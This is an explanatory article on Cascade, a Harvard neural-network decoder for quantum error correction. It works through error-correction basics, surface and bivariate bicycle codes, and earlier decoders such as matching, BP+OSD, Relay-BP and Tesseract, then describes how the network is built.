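# Cascade: Harvard's neural-network decoder for quantum error correction and the waterfall effect

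## What a quantum decoder does and what the Harvard team reported

Cascade is a decoder, a classical program that uses the results of a quantum computer's error checks to work out whether the information in the machine has flipped. Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues at Harvard described it in an April 2026 preprint, *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*. It is a convolutional neural network, a design best known from image recognition, and all the results come from simulations. The team reports that on a design called the Gross code, Cascade fails about once in 10¹⁰ rounds of checking per protected qubit when the hardware fails once in a thousand operations. That is up to 17 times less often than Relay, the best fast decoder for the same code. The team also reports that Cascade processes data three to five orders of magnitude faster than earlier decoders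 for codes of this type, and that its error rate drops much more steeply as hardware improves than the field's usual formula predicts, an effect they call the waterfall.

### Physical qubits, logical qubits and checks

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. It can hold 0, 1 or a superposition of the two, and stray fields or imperfect control pulses easily disturb it. These disturbances reduce to bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which reverse the sign between the two parts of a superposition. By 2024 the best many-qubit machines made an error in about one in a thousand two-qubit operations. Many applications need error rates below one in ten billion, as Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) noted in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*.

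Error correction is the proposed way to close that gap of seven orders of magnitude. It spreads the state of one protected qubit (the logical qubit) over many noisy hardware qubits (the physical qubits). As Preskill (2026) explains in *Quantum error correction gets real*, the protected information is then stored in a highly entangled state of the whole group, where an environment that interacts with the qubits only locally cannot access it.

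Measuring a qubit destroys its superposition, so the machine can't find errors by measuring the physical qubits directly. Instead, it measures parities, called checks or stabilizers, which show whether an odd or even number of errors has struck a small group of qubits. For each check, an extra qubit, the check qubit, interacts with each qubit in the group in turn, and the machine then measures only the check qubit. The result gives information about errors without revealing the stored value.

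### A code small enough to work by hand

A code of five ordinary bits can show what a decoder does with the checks. The code stores a 0 as 00000 and a 1 as 11111. Four checks compare neighbouring bits: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. A check gives 0 if its two bits agree and 1 if they differ. With no errors, all four checks give 0, whether the stored value is 0 or 1.

Suppose the checks come out as 1, 0, 1, 0. Only two sets of flips fit these outcomes. Either bits 2 and 3 flipped, which turns a stored 0 into 01100, or bits 1, 4 and 5 did, which turns it into 10011. If each bit flips independently with a probability of 1%, the pair has a probability of 0.01² × 0.99³, about 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the triple 0.01³ × 0.99², about 9.8 × 10⁻⁷. The pair is 99 times as likely, so the decoder should flip bits 2 and 3 back.

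This choice is wrong in about one in a hundred such cases. In those cases, bits 1, 4 and 5 had flipped, so "correcting" bits 2 and 3 leaves all five bits wrong. All four checks then give 0, so the machine doesn't detect the failure.

Four checks have 16 possible outcomes, and five bits have 32 possible sets of flips, so each outcome matches two sets. One set in each pair contains at most two flips. The decoder therefore succeeds if one or two bits flip and fails if three or more do. There are ten ways to choose three bits out of five, so the chance of failure is close to 10p³, where p is the chance that any given bit flips. At p = 1%, that is one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for an unprotected bit.

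Real checks can also give wrong results, so the machine repeats them. One pass through all the checks is called a round, and comparing rounds distinguishes a faulty check from a faulty bit. If bit 3 flips between rounds 4 and 5, the results of the two checks that include it change in round 5 and stay changed. If the bit doesn't flip but the check on bits 2 and 3 is wrong in round 5, only that check's result changes, and it changes back in round 6. The decoder's only input is the pattern of these changes across checks and rounds, called the syndrome.

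### Why the exact error does not matter

In the five-bit code, the two explanations of a syndrome always imply different stored values. But in quantum codes, each syndrome has many explanations, and large groups of them are interchangeable. In the surface code, described in the next pages, a typical check acts on four qubits at the corners of a square. On half of the squares, bit flips at two of the corners trigger the same checks as bit flips at the other two. The two errors differ by a flip of all four corners, which is one of the code's check operations and leaves every stored state unchanged.

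In *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory*, Bravyi, Cross and colleagues (2023) count a correction as a success if the guessed error and the real one differ only by a product of checks. For one logical qubit and one kind of flip, the errors that could produce a given syndrome therefore fall into two classes, those that flip the logical qubit and those that don't. The decoder only has to identify the class. Gu and colleagues built Cascade to do this by giving a yes or no for each logical quantity.

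The best answer is therefore the most likely class of errors, which may not contain the single most likely error. The probability of a class is the sum over all its members, so many unlikely errors can together outweigh the most likely one. At p = 1%, each additional fault makes an error roughly 100 times less likely. If 200 four-fault errors leave the logical qubit alone, they are together about twice as likely as a single three-fault error that flips it. A decoder that searches for the single most likely error gets such a case wrong.

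### Distance, threshold and the standard formula

The distance d of a code is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change a logical qubit without triggering any check. The five-bit code has distance 5 against bit flips, since only flipping all five bits leaves every check at 0. An ideal decoder corrects any error on fewer than d/2 qubits. The smallest error it can fail to correct affects ⌊(d+1)/2⌋ qubits, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is 3 qubits for distance 5 and 6 for distance 12.

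More distance helps only if the qubits are good enough to begin with. Each code family has a threshold, a physical error rate below which larger codes give lower logical error rates. Above it, in the words of the introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), encoding becomes "self defeating", because the added qubits bring in more errors than the added checks can handle. Well below the threshold, the usual estimate of the logical error rate is

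$$P_L \sim \left(\frac{p}{p_{th}}\right)^{\lfloor (d+1)/2 \rfloor}$$

Here $P_L$ is the logical error rate, $p$ the physical error rate and $p_{th}$ the threshold. If the threshold is 1% and the physical error rate is 0.1%, the ratio $p/p_{th}$ is one tenth. A distance-11 code has exponent 6, so its logical error rate is about 10⁻⁶, up to a constant factor. At distance 13 the rate falls to about 10⁻⁷. Raising the distance by two divides the logical error rate by the suppression factor Λ, which is 10 in this example and roughly $p_{th}/p$ in general.

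The exponent in the formula is the weight of the lightest fatal error, as in the 10p³ of the five-bit code. The formula thus rests on the assumption that the lightest fatal errors cause most failures, which does not hold in the waterfall.

Measured values of Λ are still well below 10. On a superconducting chip, Google Quantum AI found Λ = 2.14 for surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7, with a logical error rate of 0.143% per round at distance 7. If Λ stayed at 2.14, reaching one logical error per million rounds would require increasing the distance from 7 to 27, which takes 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit.

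Λ also depends on the decoder. Google obtained its 2.14 with a neural-network decoder. On the same chip, an ensemble of decoders of an older type gave 2.04 and a distance-7 error rate of 0.171%. The choice of decoder alone changed the logical error rate by about a fifth.

### The two code families

Gu and colleagues tested Cascade on surface codes and on bivariate bicycle codes.

A surface code is laid out on a square grid. Its checks come in two types, one for bit flips and one for phase flips, on alternating squares, and each check touches four neighbouring data qubits (two at the edges). A patch of distance d encodes one logical qubit in d² data qubits and needs d² − 1 check qubits, for a total of 2d² − 1. The design suits chips on which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, and its threshold is close to 1%, high by the standards of the field. Its weakness is that it needs many physical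 qubits. At distance 19, the largest size for which Gu and colleagues trained a network, one logical qubit takes 721 of them. *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (Jin, Yelin and Gu, 2026), the November follow-up that put a decoder related to Cascade on a dedicated chip, uses the same distance.

Bravyi and colleagues at IBM introduced bivariate bicycle codes, which encode several logical qubits in one block. They are quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, meaning that each check touches only a few qubits. The qubits sit on a rectangular grid whose opposite edges join to form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Each check touches six data qubits, and in a suitable layout four of them are next to the check and two are farther away.

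"Bivariate" refers to polynomials in two variables, x for a step around the torus one way and y for a step around the other. In the code that matters most here, the torus has 12 × 6 sites, each with one data qubit from a left set and one from a right set, for 144 in total. The polynomials x³ + y + y² and y³ + x + x² define every check. A check of one type touches three left qubits, at the offsets in the first polynomial, and three right qubits, at the offsets in the second. Checks of the other type follow the same rule with the steps reversed and the two sets swapped. Shifting one check of each type around the torus produces all the others.

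The Gross code has 144 data qubits, 12 logical qubits and a distance of 12, which coding theorists write as 144,12,12. Its nickname comes from "gross", an old word for twelve dozen. Gu and colleagues also tested a smaller and a larger related code.

| Code | Data qubits | Check qubits | Logical qubits | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface code, distance 7 | 49 | 48 | 1 | 97 |
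| Surface code, distance 11 | 121 | 120 | 1 | 241 |
| Surface code, distance 19 | 361 | 360 | 1 | 721 |
| Bivariate bicycle 72,12,6 | 72 | 72 | 12 | 12 |
| Gross code 144,12,12 | 144 | 144 | 12 | 24 |
| Bivariate bicycle 288,12,18 | 288 | 288 | 12 | 48 |

Check qubits are easy to overlook in such comparisons. Gu and colleagues' project page describes the Gross code as 12 logical qubits in 144 physical ones, but this counts only the data qubits. With check qubits, a machine needs 288. That is still far fewer than the nearly 3,000 physical qubits that Bravyi and colleagues estimated surface codes would need to protect 12 logical qubits about as well. Twelve surface-code patches of distance 11 would use 2,892.

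The Gross code, however, needs long-range wiring. Its connections would cross on a single flat layer, but Bravyi and colleagues proved that two layers are enough to avoid crossings. *Demonstration of low-overhead quantum error correction codes* (2025) reports a hardware experiment with an [18,4,4] code, a small member of the same family that holds four logical qubits in 18 data qubits.

The Gross code's distance of 12 counts only errors on data qubits, but a single fault during a check measurement can spread to several data qubits. Bravyi and colleagues found that ten faults in the measurement circuit are enough to change a logical qubit of the code undetected. Using 10 instead of 12 in the standard formula lowers the exponent from 6 to 5.

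### How a simulated test works

Researchers measure a logical error rate with a memory experiment, in which the machine only stores a known state. They prepare the logical qubit, run several rounds of checks, and then measure every data qubit. The decoder uses the syndrome to predict whether the logical qubit flipped. The shot counts as a failure if the final readout, after correction for any predicted flip, differs from the prepared state. Google Quantum AI ran such experiments for up to 250 rounds, with 100,000 shots for each duration.

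A simulation follows the same steps with randomly generated faults in place of physical ones. The simulator computes the syndrome these faults would cause and records whether they flipped the logical qubit. The decoder receives only the syndrome, and it fails on any shot where its answer disagrees with the record. Gu and colleagues simulated a number of rounds equal to the code's distance, a common choice.

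The outcome depends heavily on which operations can fail. *Layer codes as quantum memories* (2026) describes the three usual noise models. In the code-capacity model, only the data qubits have errors. The phenomenological model adds faulty measurements. In the circuit-level model, every preparation, gate, idle step and measurement can fail independently. This is the most realistic of the three, and Cascade's headline results are based on it.

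*Logical Neural Belief Propagation for Linear-Complexity Decoding of Surface Codes* (2026) describes a standard surface-code test. An error occurs with probability p after each gate, and on each data qubit before each round. Each of the three possible single-qubit errors has probability p/3, and each of the fifteen possible two-qubit errors has probability p/15. Resets and measurements each give the wrong result with probability p. At p = 0.1%, a particular two-qubit error occurs about once in every 15,000 uses of a two-qubit gate.

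Physical error rates from different noise models are not comparable. When only data qubits fail and the decoder treats bit and phase flips separately, the surface code's threshold can be as high as 10.9%, according to *Quantum Error Correction*, roughly ten times the circuit-level value. Gu and colleagues report Cascade's accuracy at circuit-level rates of 0.1% or 0.2%, but compare network designs under data-only noise at 8%. Simulations also differ in whether they apply idle errors once per round or at every time step, and this choice can change which of two codes performs better, according to *Layer codes as quantum memories*.

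The published error rates also can't be compared directly, because Gu and colleagues quote them per logical qubit per round, while Bravyi and colleagues quote them per round for the whole block. The Bravyi figure of 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Gross code at p = 0.1% corresponds to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per round for each of the code's twelve logical qubits.

### What the factor of 17 compares

News coverage of the preprint led with the number 17 and was often vague about what it measured. The Quantum Insider's *AI Decoder Could Cut Quantum Errors by Up to 17×, Study Finds* named neither the code nor the rival decoder in its headline. Quantum Intel's *Could AI-Powered Decoders Solve Quantum Computing's Error Problem?* filled in the blank wrongly. It described a 17-fold gain over minimum-weight perfect matching, the standard surface-code decoder, on surface codes. (It also credited the work to a lead researcher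 who is not among the authors.)

The 17-fold reduction in error rate is relative to Relay, a decoder from IBM, on the Gross code at p = 0.1%. PostQuantum's *Harvard's Cascade Neural Decoder Cuts Quantum Error Rates 17×, Reveals Waterfall Effect* (2026) reports this correctly. Gu, Bonilla Ataides and Lukin call Relay "the strongest iterative variant" in an abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, that has the same title as the preprint. The abstract gives Cascade an error rate about 4,000 times lower than that of more widely used iterative decoders, and level with that of a near-optimal search decoder that is far too slow to run alongside a quantum computer. The 17-fold improvement is therefore over the best fast decoder, and slow decoders could already match Cascade's accuracy.

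On surface codes, Cascade's advantage over matching depends on the size of the code. At p = 0.2%, Gu and colleagues report Λ of about 8.4 for Cascade and 5.0 for matching, so Cascade's advantage grows by a factor of about 1.7 each time the code distance rises by two.

### The authors' interests

All four authors declared ties to QuEra Computing, which builds neutral-atom quantum computers. As PostQuantum reported, Mikhail Lukin is a co-founder, shareholder and chief scientist, Susanne Yelin is the spouse of a shareholder, and Andi Gu and J. Pablo Bonilla Ataides have worked for the company as consultants. These ties matter most for the preprint's claims about hardware. On a graphics processor, Cascade is fast enough for neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines, which allow about a millisecond per round, but too slow for superconducting chips, which finish a round in about a microsecond.

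## Earlier decoders and where they fall short

By early 2026, surface codes had decoders that were fast and fairly accurate. For quantum LDPC codes such as the Gross code, a decoder could be fast or close to optimal, but not both. Much of the difference comes from how many checks an error triggers, meaning how many check outcomes change from one round to the next. A bit flip triggers at most two checks on a surface code and three on the Gross code.

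### Matching on surface codes

The standard surface-code decoder, minimum-weight perfect matching, turns the syndrome into a problem about paths on a graph. In *Sparse Blossom* (Higgott and Gidney, 2023), each node of this graph is one check in one round, and each edge is a possible fault that joins the two checks it triggers. A bit flip joins two neighbouring checks, and a faulty measurement joins the same check in two consecutive rounds. A fault at the patch's boundary may trigger only one check, so its edge connects that check to the boundary.

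Each edge has weight ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of that fault, so rarer faults weigh more. Adding weights amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the lightest set of edges that accounts for every triggered check is the most likely set of faults.

In the five-bit code, the four checks form a row. Bits 2, 3 and 4 are the edges between neighbouring checks, and bits 1 and 5 connect the end checks to the boundary. At p = 1%, each edge has a weight of ln 99, about 4.6. If the first and third checks trigger, the decoder can join them through bits 2 and 3, for a total weight of 9.2, or connect the first to the boundary through bit 1 and the third through bits 4 and 5, for a total of 13.8. It picks the option with the lower total, as before.

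Matching is guaranteed to correct any error on up to (d − 1)/2 qubits. If the real error is that small, the decoder's guess is no larger, so the two together cover fewer than d qubits, which is too few to flip the logical qubit.

An algorithm that Jack Edmonds published in the 1960s finds the lightest pairing efficiently, without trying every one. In a simple implementation, the worst-case time grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of nodes. Higgott and Gidney's version exploits the fact that triggered checks usually lie close together when errors are rare. At p = 0.1%, it decodes a distance-17 surface code in under a microsecond per round on one processor core, and a distance-29 code in 3.5 microseconds.

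Matching loses accuracy in two ways. It finds the most likely error instead of the most likely class of errors. It also decodes bit flips and phase flips on separate graphs, and ordinary matching doesn't use the correlation between them. In the standard noise model, a qubit is equally likely to have a bit flip alone, a phase flip alone, or both (a Y error), so a qubit with a bit flip has a 50% chance of having a phase flip too.

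Austin Fowler proposed a remedy, correlated matching, in *Optimal complexity correction of correlated errors in the surface code* (2013). As *Efficient near-optimal decoding of the surface code through ensembling* (2024) describes it, the decoder matches both graphs, lowers the weights of edges that the other graph's solution makes more likely, and matches again. In Gu and colleagues' simulations at p = 0.2%, correlated matching raises the suppression factor Λ from 5.0 to 7.8. *Complementary-gap post-selection in the surface code under depolarizing noise* (2026) places its failure rates between those of ordinary matching and exact maximum-likelihood decoding, which picks the most likely class.

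### Union-find

Union-find gives up a little of matching's accuracy for speed. *Almost-linear time decoding algorithm for topological codes* (Delfosse and Nickerson, 2017) describes the decoder, which starts with each triggered check as its own cluster. Away from the boundary, errors inside a cluster could have produced its triggered checks only if the number of those checks is even. The decoder therefore grows every odd cluster by half an edge at a time and merges clusters that meet. Two odd clusters form an even one, which stops growing. Once no odd clusters remain, a quick final pass picks a set of errors inside the clusters.

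Like matching, the method is guaranteed to correct any error on fewer than d/2 qubits. Each time an odd cluster grows, it covers at least one more half-edge of the real error. An error on s qubits therefore needs at most 2s steps, after which no cluster is wider than 2s edges. If 2s is less than d, no cluster can span the code, so the correction can't flip the logical qubit.

The union-find decoder's worst-case running time is almost proportional to the number of qubits. On the toric code, a surface code wrapped around a torus, Delfosse and Nickerson found that it has a threshold of 2.6% with faulty measurements, compared with 2.9% for matching.

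### Why matching does not carry over

In the Gross code, each data qubit belongs to three checks of each type, so a single bit flip triggers three checks. An edge connects only two checks, so it can't represent this fault. Union-find has the same problem, because an even number of triggered checks in a cluster no longer guarantees that errors within the cluster can explain them. Versions for LDPC codes have to solve a system of equations for each cluster instead. *Probing the real-time decoding accuracy bounds in trapped ion architectures* (Meinking, Takou and Brown, 2026) compared four decoders on bivariate bicycle codes and found that union-find was the fastest and the least accurate.

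*A matching decoder for bivariate bicycle codes* (Sahay, Williamson and Brown, 2026) describes a partial way around the obstacle. Within certain subsets of the checks, every error triggers an even number of checks. One such subset of the Gross code contains 36 of the 72 checks of one type, and any single bit flip triggers none or two of them. Matching works on each subset, and the decoder combines the results into a correction.

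However, each subset leaves out part of the syndrome, and on some codes the basic version fails on errors far smaller than d/2. Adding belief propagation, described next, removes most of these failures. Sahay and colleagues tested the method only with noise on data qubits and measurements, not with full circuit-level noise.

### Belief propagation and trapping sets

Belief propagation works on any code, because its graph has a node for each possible fault and connects that node to every check the fault triggers, however many there are. The algorithm estimates each fault's probability by passing numbers back and forth along these connections. A positive number means the fault probably did not happen, a negative number means it probably did, and the size gives the confidence. The starting value for fault j is λⱼ = ln((1 − pⱼ)/pⱼ), the same quantity as the edge weight in matching.

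Müller, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Improved belief propagation is sufficient for real-time decoding of quantum memory*, use a common version with two update rules. The message from check i to fault j is

$$\mu_{i\to j} = (-1)^{\sigma_i}\Big(\prod_{j'\neq j}\operatorname{sgn}\nu_{j'\to i}\Big)\min_{j'\neq j}|\nu_{j'\to i}|$$

and the reply from fault j to check i is

$$\nu_{j\to i} = \lambda_j + \sum_{i'\neq i}\mu_{i'\to j}$$

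Here σᵢ is 1 if check i triggered and 0 if not. The sign of the check's message gives the value that fault j must take to agree with the check, given the current guesses for the check's other faults. The message's size equals that of the least certain of those guesses. The reply is the sum of the starting value and the messages from all the other checks.

After each iteration, the decoder adds all incoming messages to λⱼ and marks fault j as present if the total is negative. It stops when the marked faults reproduce the syndrome. All nodes can update at once, which makes the method very fast on parallel hardware.

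On a graph without loops, belief propagation decodes optimally, but the graphs of quantum LDPC codes always contain short loops. Different errors can also explain the same syndrome equally well. *Quantum Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (2025), a tutorial, illustrates this with a symmetric set of four qubits. In a surface code, these could be the corners of a square whose joint flip is a check operation. Four surrounding checks each touch two neighbouring corners, along with two outside qubits that do not affect the result here. If the corners are numbered 1 to 4 around the square, flips on corners 1 and 3 trigger all four checks, and so do flips on corners 2 and 4. Either correction would be right, because the two differ only by the check operation.

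Belief propagation finds neither. At p = 1%:

| Iteration | Message from each check | Total at each corner | Corners marked as flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.6 | 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6 = −4.6 | all four |
| 2 | 0 | 4.6 | none |
| 3 | −4.6 | −4.6 | all four |

In iteration 1, every corner starts at 4.6, so each check pushes both of its corners towards a flip. But with all four corners flipped, each check has two flipped corners and should not have triggered. The replies are then 4.6 − 4.6 = 0, so the checks' next messages are 0 and the totals return to 4.6. This pattern repeats forever, and more iterations can't help because the four corners always have identical totals, so the decoder marks either all of them or none.

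A trapping set is a set of qubits on which the decoder gets stuck in this way. Raveendran and Vasić (2020) note in *Trapping Sets of Quantum LDPC Codes* that the four-qubit kind occurs throughout surface codes. In a bicycle code with 254 data qubits, they found 127 copies of a ten-qubit kind, in which two different five-qubit errors trigger the same checks. Other trapping sets come from short loops, as in classical codes. Because a few faults can cause a failure, the logical error rate stops falling steeply at low p, regardless of the code's distance.

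### Repairing belief propagation: BP+OSD

Ordered-statistics decoding (OSD) takes over when belief propagation fails to settle. It ranks the possible faults by their final totals and keeps just enough of the most likely ones to explain any syndrome. It then assumes no other faults occurred and solves the check equations for those it kept. In the four-corner example, the totals are tied, so OSD might discard corner 4 and treat it as unflipped. The equations then force flips on corners 1 and 3 and none on corner 2, which is a correct answer. Higher-order versions also try adding a few of the discarded faults and keep the most likely solution.

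This combination, BP+OSD, was the first generally useful decoder for quantum LDPC codes and became the usual benchmark. Its weakness is the equation solving, whose worst-case running time grows with the cube of the code size. Blue, Avlani and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning Decoding of Circuit-Level Noise for Bivariate Bicycle Codes* that BP+OSD's slowest runs took up to ten times as long as its average run. When they gave it both types of checks at once on the Gross code, decoding took 68 seconds on average and 468 at worst. The usual practice is therefore to decode bit flips and phase flips separately, which ignores Y errors.

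### Repairing belief propagation: Relay-BP

IBM's Relay-BP, the decoder called Relay in comparisons with Cascade, avoids equation solving and changes belief propagation itself. Müller and colleagues replace the fixed starting value λⱼ in the update rule with one that depends on the previous iteration:

$$\Lambda_j(t) = (1-\gamma_j)\,\lambda_j + \gamma_j\,M_j(t-1)$$

Here Mⱼ(t − 1) is the fault's total after the previous iteration, and γⱼ is its memory strength. If every γⱼ is 0, this is ordinary belief propagation. Giving all faults the same positive strength dampens oscillations but leaves the four corners identical, so the decoder remains stuck.

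Giving the corners different strengths breaks the tie. Suppose corners 2 and 4 have a strength of 0.6 and corners 1 and 3 have none. The first iteration again gives −4.6 everywhere. In the second, the checks' messages are 0, so corners 1 and 3 return to 4.6, while corners 2 and 4 get 0.4 × 4.6 − 0.6 × 4.6, about −0.9. The decoder marks only corners 2 and 4, which reproduces the syndrome.

Since nobody knows in advance which strengths will work, Relay-BP draws them at random and makes a series of attempts called legs. For the Gross code, the strengths range from −0.24 to 0.66. The first leg runs for up to 80 iterations and later legs for up to 60, with each leg passing its final totals to the next. The decoder stops after finding a set number of solutions or reaching the maximum number of legs, and returns the most likely solution it has found.

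Passing the totals from one leg to the next lowers both the logical error rate and the number of iterations. In a test on the Gross code at p = 0.3%, Relay-BP had a logical error rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶ after an average of 331 iterations, compared with 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ after 578 when each leg started afresh.

At the same physical error rate, Relay-BP made about a tenth as many errors as BP+OSD when it decoded bit and phase flips separately, and about a hundredth as many when it decoded them together. Müller and colleagues estimated that a dedicated chip would have time for about 600 iterations per shot on a superconducting machine. *Real-time decoding of the gross code memory with FPGAs* (2025) later presented a hardware version of the decoder.

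Relay-BP has no guarantee like the one matching has. Müller and colleagues say the importance of negative memory strengths is an open question. Meinking and colleagues report that the best settings depend heavily on the code and that some of their runs never found a valid solution, especially at higher physical error rates.

### Tesseract

*Tesseract* (Aghababaie Beni, Higgott and Shutty, 2025), from Google Quantum AI, approximates an exact decoding method to make it faster. It searches through sets of faults, starting with the empty set and adding one fault at a time until the set reproduces the syndrome. Each fault has a weight, and the most likely error is the set with the lowest total weight that reproduces the syndrome.

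The number of possible fault sets grows exponentially, so Tesseract uses A*, a standard path-finding method, to decide which to examine next. A* adds the weight of the faults chosen so far to a lower bound on the weight still needed. To compute that bound, Tesseract divides each fault's weight among the unexplained checks it triggers, takes the smallest share for each check, and adds up these shares.

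In the four-corner example, each flip has weight 4.6 and explains two checks, so the smallest share is 2.3 per check. The lower bound for all four checks is therefore 9.2, which is also the total weight of either correct answer. After adding corner 1, the search can add corner 3 and finish at 9.2. Adding corner 2 instead would also bring the total to 9.2 but leave two checks unexplained, so the search sets that branch aside.

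The search as described so far is guaranteed to find the most likely error. To save time, Tesseract also skips sets that leave many more checks unexplained than the best set so far, and it limits how many candidates it stores. These shortcuts remove the guarantee, as Javed, Garcia-Herrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Belief Propagation-Informed Tesseract Decoding of Quantum LDPC Codes*.

Aghababaie Beni and colleagues tested Tesseract on surface codes and colour codes, another family of codes on a flat layout. At p = 0.1% or below, it was nearly as accurate as an exact solver and about five times faster. On bivariate bicycle codes, Tesseract and the exact solver both made 10 to 100 times fewer errors than BP+OSD.

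Weaker decoders also made the Gross code's advantage over surface codes look smaller. With BP+OSD for the Gross code and correlated matching for surface codes, the Gross code needed about 10 times fewer qubits for the same protection. With Tesseract decoding both, it needed 14 to 19 times fewer.

Tesseract is too slow to run alongside most quantum computers. Gu and colleagues report that it takes up to a second per shot. *Accelerating the Tesseract Decoder for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) describes a faster version of the software that uses the same search.

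### Earlier neural decoders

A neural decoder learns from example shots how syndromes relate to logical flips. Its running time is the same for every syndrome, which avoids the slow outliers of BP+OSD. But it is hard to train because the number of possible syndromes grows exponentially with the size of the code.

Google's AlphaQubit (2024), a neural network, outperformed older decoders on Google's superconducting chip. According to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), it handled surface codes up to distance 11 but took about 24 microseconds per round, far too slow to keep up with such a chip.

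Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025) introduced its successor, AlphaQubit 2, in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*. The network keeps a list of numbers for each check. Recurrent layers update each list as new rounds arrive, and transformer layers, the design used in language models, exchange information between checks across the whole code. A final stage predicts whether the logical qubit flipped. Training starts with small codes and short experiments, then moves on to larger codes and longer experiments.

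In simulation at a physical error rate of 0.15%, AlphaQubit 2 reached a logical error rate of 7.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per round on a distance-23 surface code, close to the best slow decoders. It took less than 100 microseconds per round, which is fast enough for neutral atoms and trapped ions. A smaller version ran in under a microsecond on Google's AI chips for surface codes up to distance 11, but at distance 11 its error rate was about twice that of the full network. Senior and colleagues tested AlphaQubit 2 only on surface and colour codes.

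Blue and colleagues trained a recurrent transformer to decode bivariate bicycle codes under circuit-level noise. Twelve logical qubits have 4,096 possible combinations of flips, so the network predicts the flips one qubit at a time, using its earlier predictions. On the 72-qubit code at a physical error rate of 0.1%, it made about 4.5 times fewer errors than BP+OSD, though 5.4 times more than an exact search for the most likely error. On the Gross code, it matched BP+OSD at rates of 0.3% to 0.7% but was about seven times worse at 0.1%. Blue and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was failing on errors small enough for BP+OSD to correct.

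### What was missing in early 2026

| Decoder | Codes | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Surface | Good | About 1 µs per round at distance 17 |
| Correlated matching | Surface | Better than matching | Somewhat slower than matching |
| Union-find | Surface; adapted for LDPC | Slightly below matching; low on LDPC | Very fast |
| Belief propagation | Any | Poor on quantum codes | Very fast on parallel chips |
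| BP+OSD | Any | Moderate | Slow, with long outliers |
| Relay-BP | Any | Between BP+OSD and Tesseract on the Gross code | Fast on dedicated chips |
| Tesseract | Any LDPC, including surface | Near-optimal | Up to 1 s per shot |
| AlphaQubit 2 | Surface, colour | Near-optimal | Under 100 µs per round; small version under 1 µs to distance 11 |
| Blue and colleagues' network | Bivariate bicycle | Above BP+OSD on the 72-qubit code, below it on the Gross code at low p | Constant; over ten times faster than average BP+OSD on the Gross code |

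Gu and colleagues write that no existing decoder for quantum LDPC codes was both fast and accurate, although Müller and colleagues had already claimed both qualities for Relay-BP. They disagree about what counts as accurate. Relay-BP clearly beat BP+OSD, but on the Gross code at p = 0.1% it still made many times more errors than Tesseract. The open problem was to reach Tesseract's accuracy fast enough for a quantum computer to use.

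Blue and colleagues mention two other neural networks that did beat BP+OSD on the Gross code. One of them had a different design and almost seven times as much training data as theirs, so their network's poor result on the larger code may have been due more to its design and training than to a limit of the neural-network approach.

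## How the network is built and trained

Cascade keeps the local, simultaneous updates of belief propagation, but it learns its update rules from simulated examples instead of following fixed ones.

### One syndrome's path through the network

Cascade's input is the syndrome of a whole memory experiment, which has one bit for each site, meaning one check in one round. A distance-19 surface code has 360 checks, so 19 rounds give 360 × 19 = 6,840 bits.

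The first layer replaces each bit with a list of H numbers, where H is the width of the network (512 in the largest network for the Gross code). At this point there are only two different lists, one for each bit value, and training determines the numbers in both. The lists are long so that later layers have room to store intermediate results at each site.

A stack of L convolutional blocks then updates the lists. Gu and colleagues write the central step of each block as

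$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} W^{(l)}_{\delta(u,v)}\, h_u^{(l)} + W^{(l)}_{\text{self}}\, h_v^{(l)}$$

Here v is the site being updated, $h_v^{(l)}$ is its list after l layers, and u runs over $\mathcal{N}(v)$, the neighbouring sites in space and time. Each W is a matrix of learned numbers that turns one list into another. The step from v to u, written δ(u,v), determines which matrix applies. For example, one matrix applies to the neighbour one place to the right in the same round, and another to the same check one round earlier. $W_{\text{self}}$ applies to the site's own list. On a surface code, the site and its neighbours form a 3 × 3 × 3 cube, so each layer has 26 matrices for the neighbours and one for the site itself.

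Between these steps, the network applies a nonlinear function called SiLU to every number. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Without it, the stack would reduce to a single weighted sum, which cannot compute a parity, such as whether an odd number of errors crossed a line.

Suppose one data qubit in the middle of a surface-code patch flips between rounds 4 and 5. In round 5, the flip triggers two diagonally neighbouring checks of the same type. In the first block, each triggered site receives the other's list through the matrix for that diagonal step, so its new list can record that one flipped qubit explains both. A faulty measurement would instead trigger the same check in two consecutive rounds. Those two sites exchange lists through the matrices for steps in time, so their new lists can record a measurement error. The network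 need not store its results in this form, but one block is enough to do so.

### Why the rules are local, shared and directional

The update rule matches three regularities of the codes. One is that a single fault triggers checks that are close together in space and time, so a site can get much useful information from its immediate neighbours. Whether the logical qubit flipped depends on the whole code, so the network uses a stack of blocks to determine it. Early blocks can account for small clusters of triggered checks, which leaves fewer and larger patterns for later blocks. The last blocks then only have to determine how the remaining errors run across the code.

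The codes also look the same from almost every site. If all the errors move one place to the right, so does the syndrome. The network can therefore use one set of matrices at every site, so the number of weights in a layer doesn't grow with the size of the code, and a pattern learned in one place can be used everywhere else. This symmetry breaks down at the edges of a surface code, where the network fills in zeros for missing neighbours, but the Gross code has no edges because it is laid out on a torus.

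Direction matters because different neighbours carry different information. On a surface code, a check's diagonal neighbour is of the same type, while its horizontal neighbour is of the opposite type. Belief propagation ignores these differences, which is why it gets stuck in the four-corner example. Cascade applies different matrices to messages from different directions, so the tie does not arise.

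Gu and colleagues point out that an earlier decoder, a cellular automaton with hand-written rules, already had all three properties and provably works on the surface code. Their decoder learns its rules instead, and the rules act on lists of hundreds of numbers.

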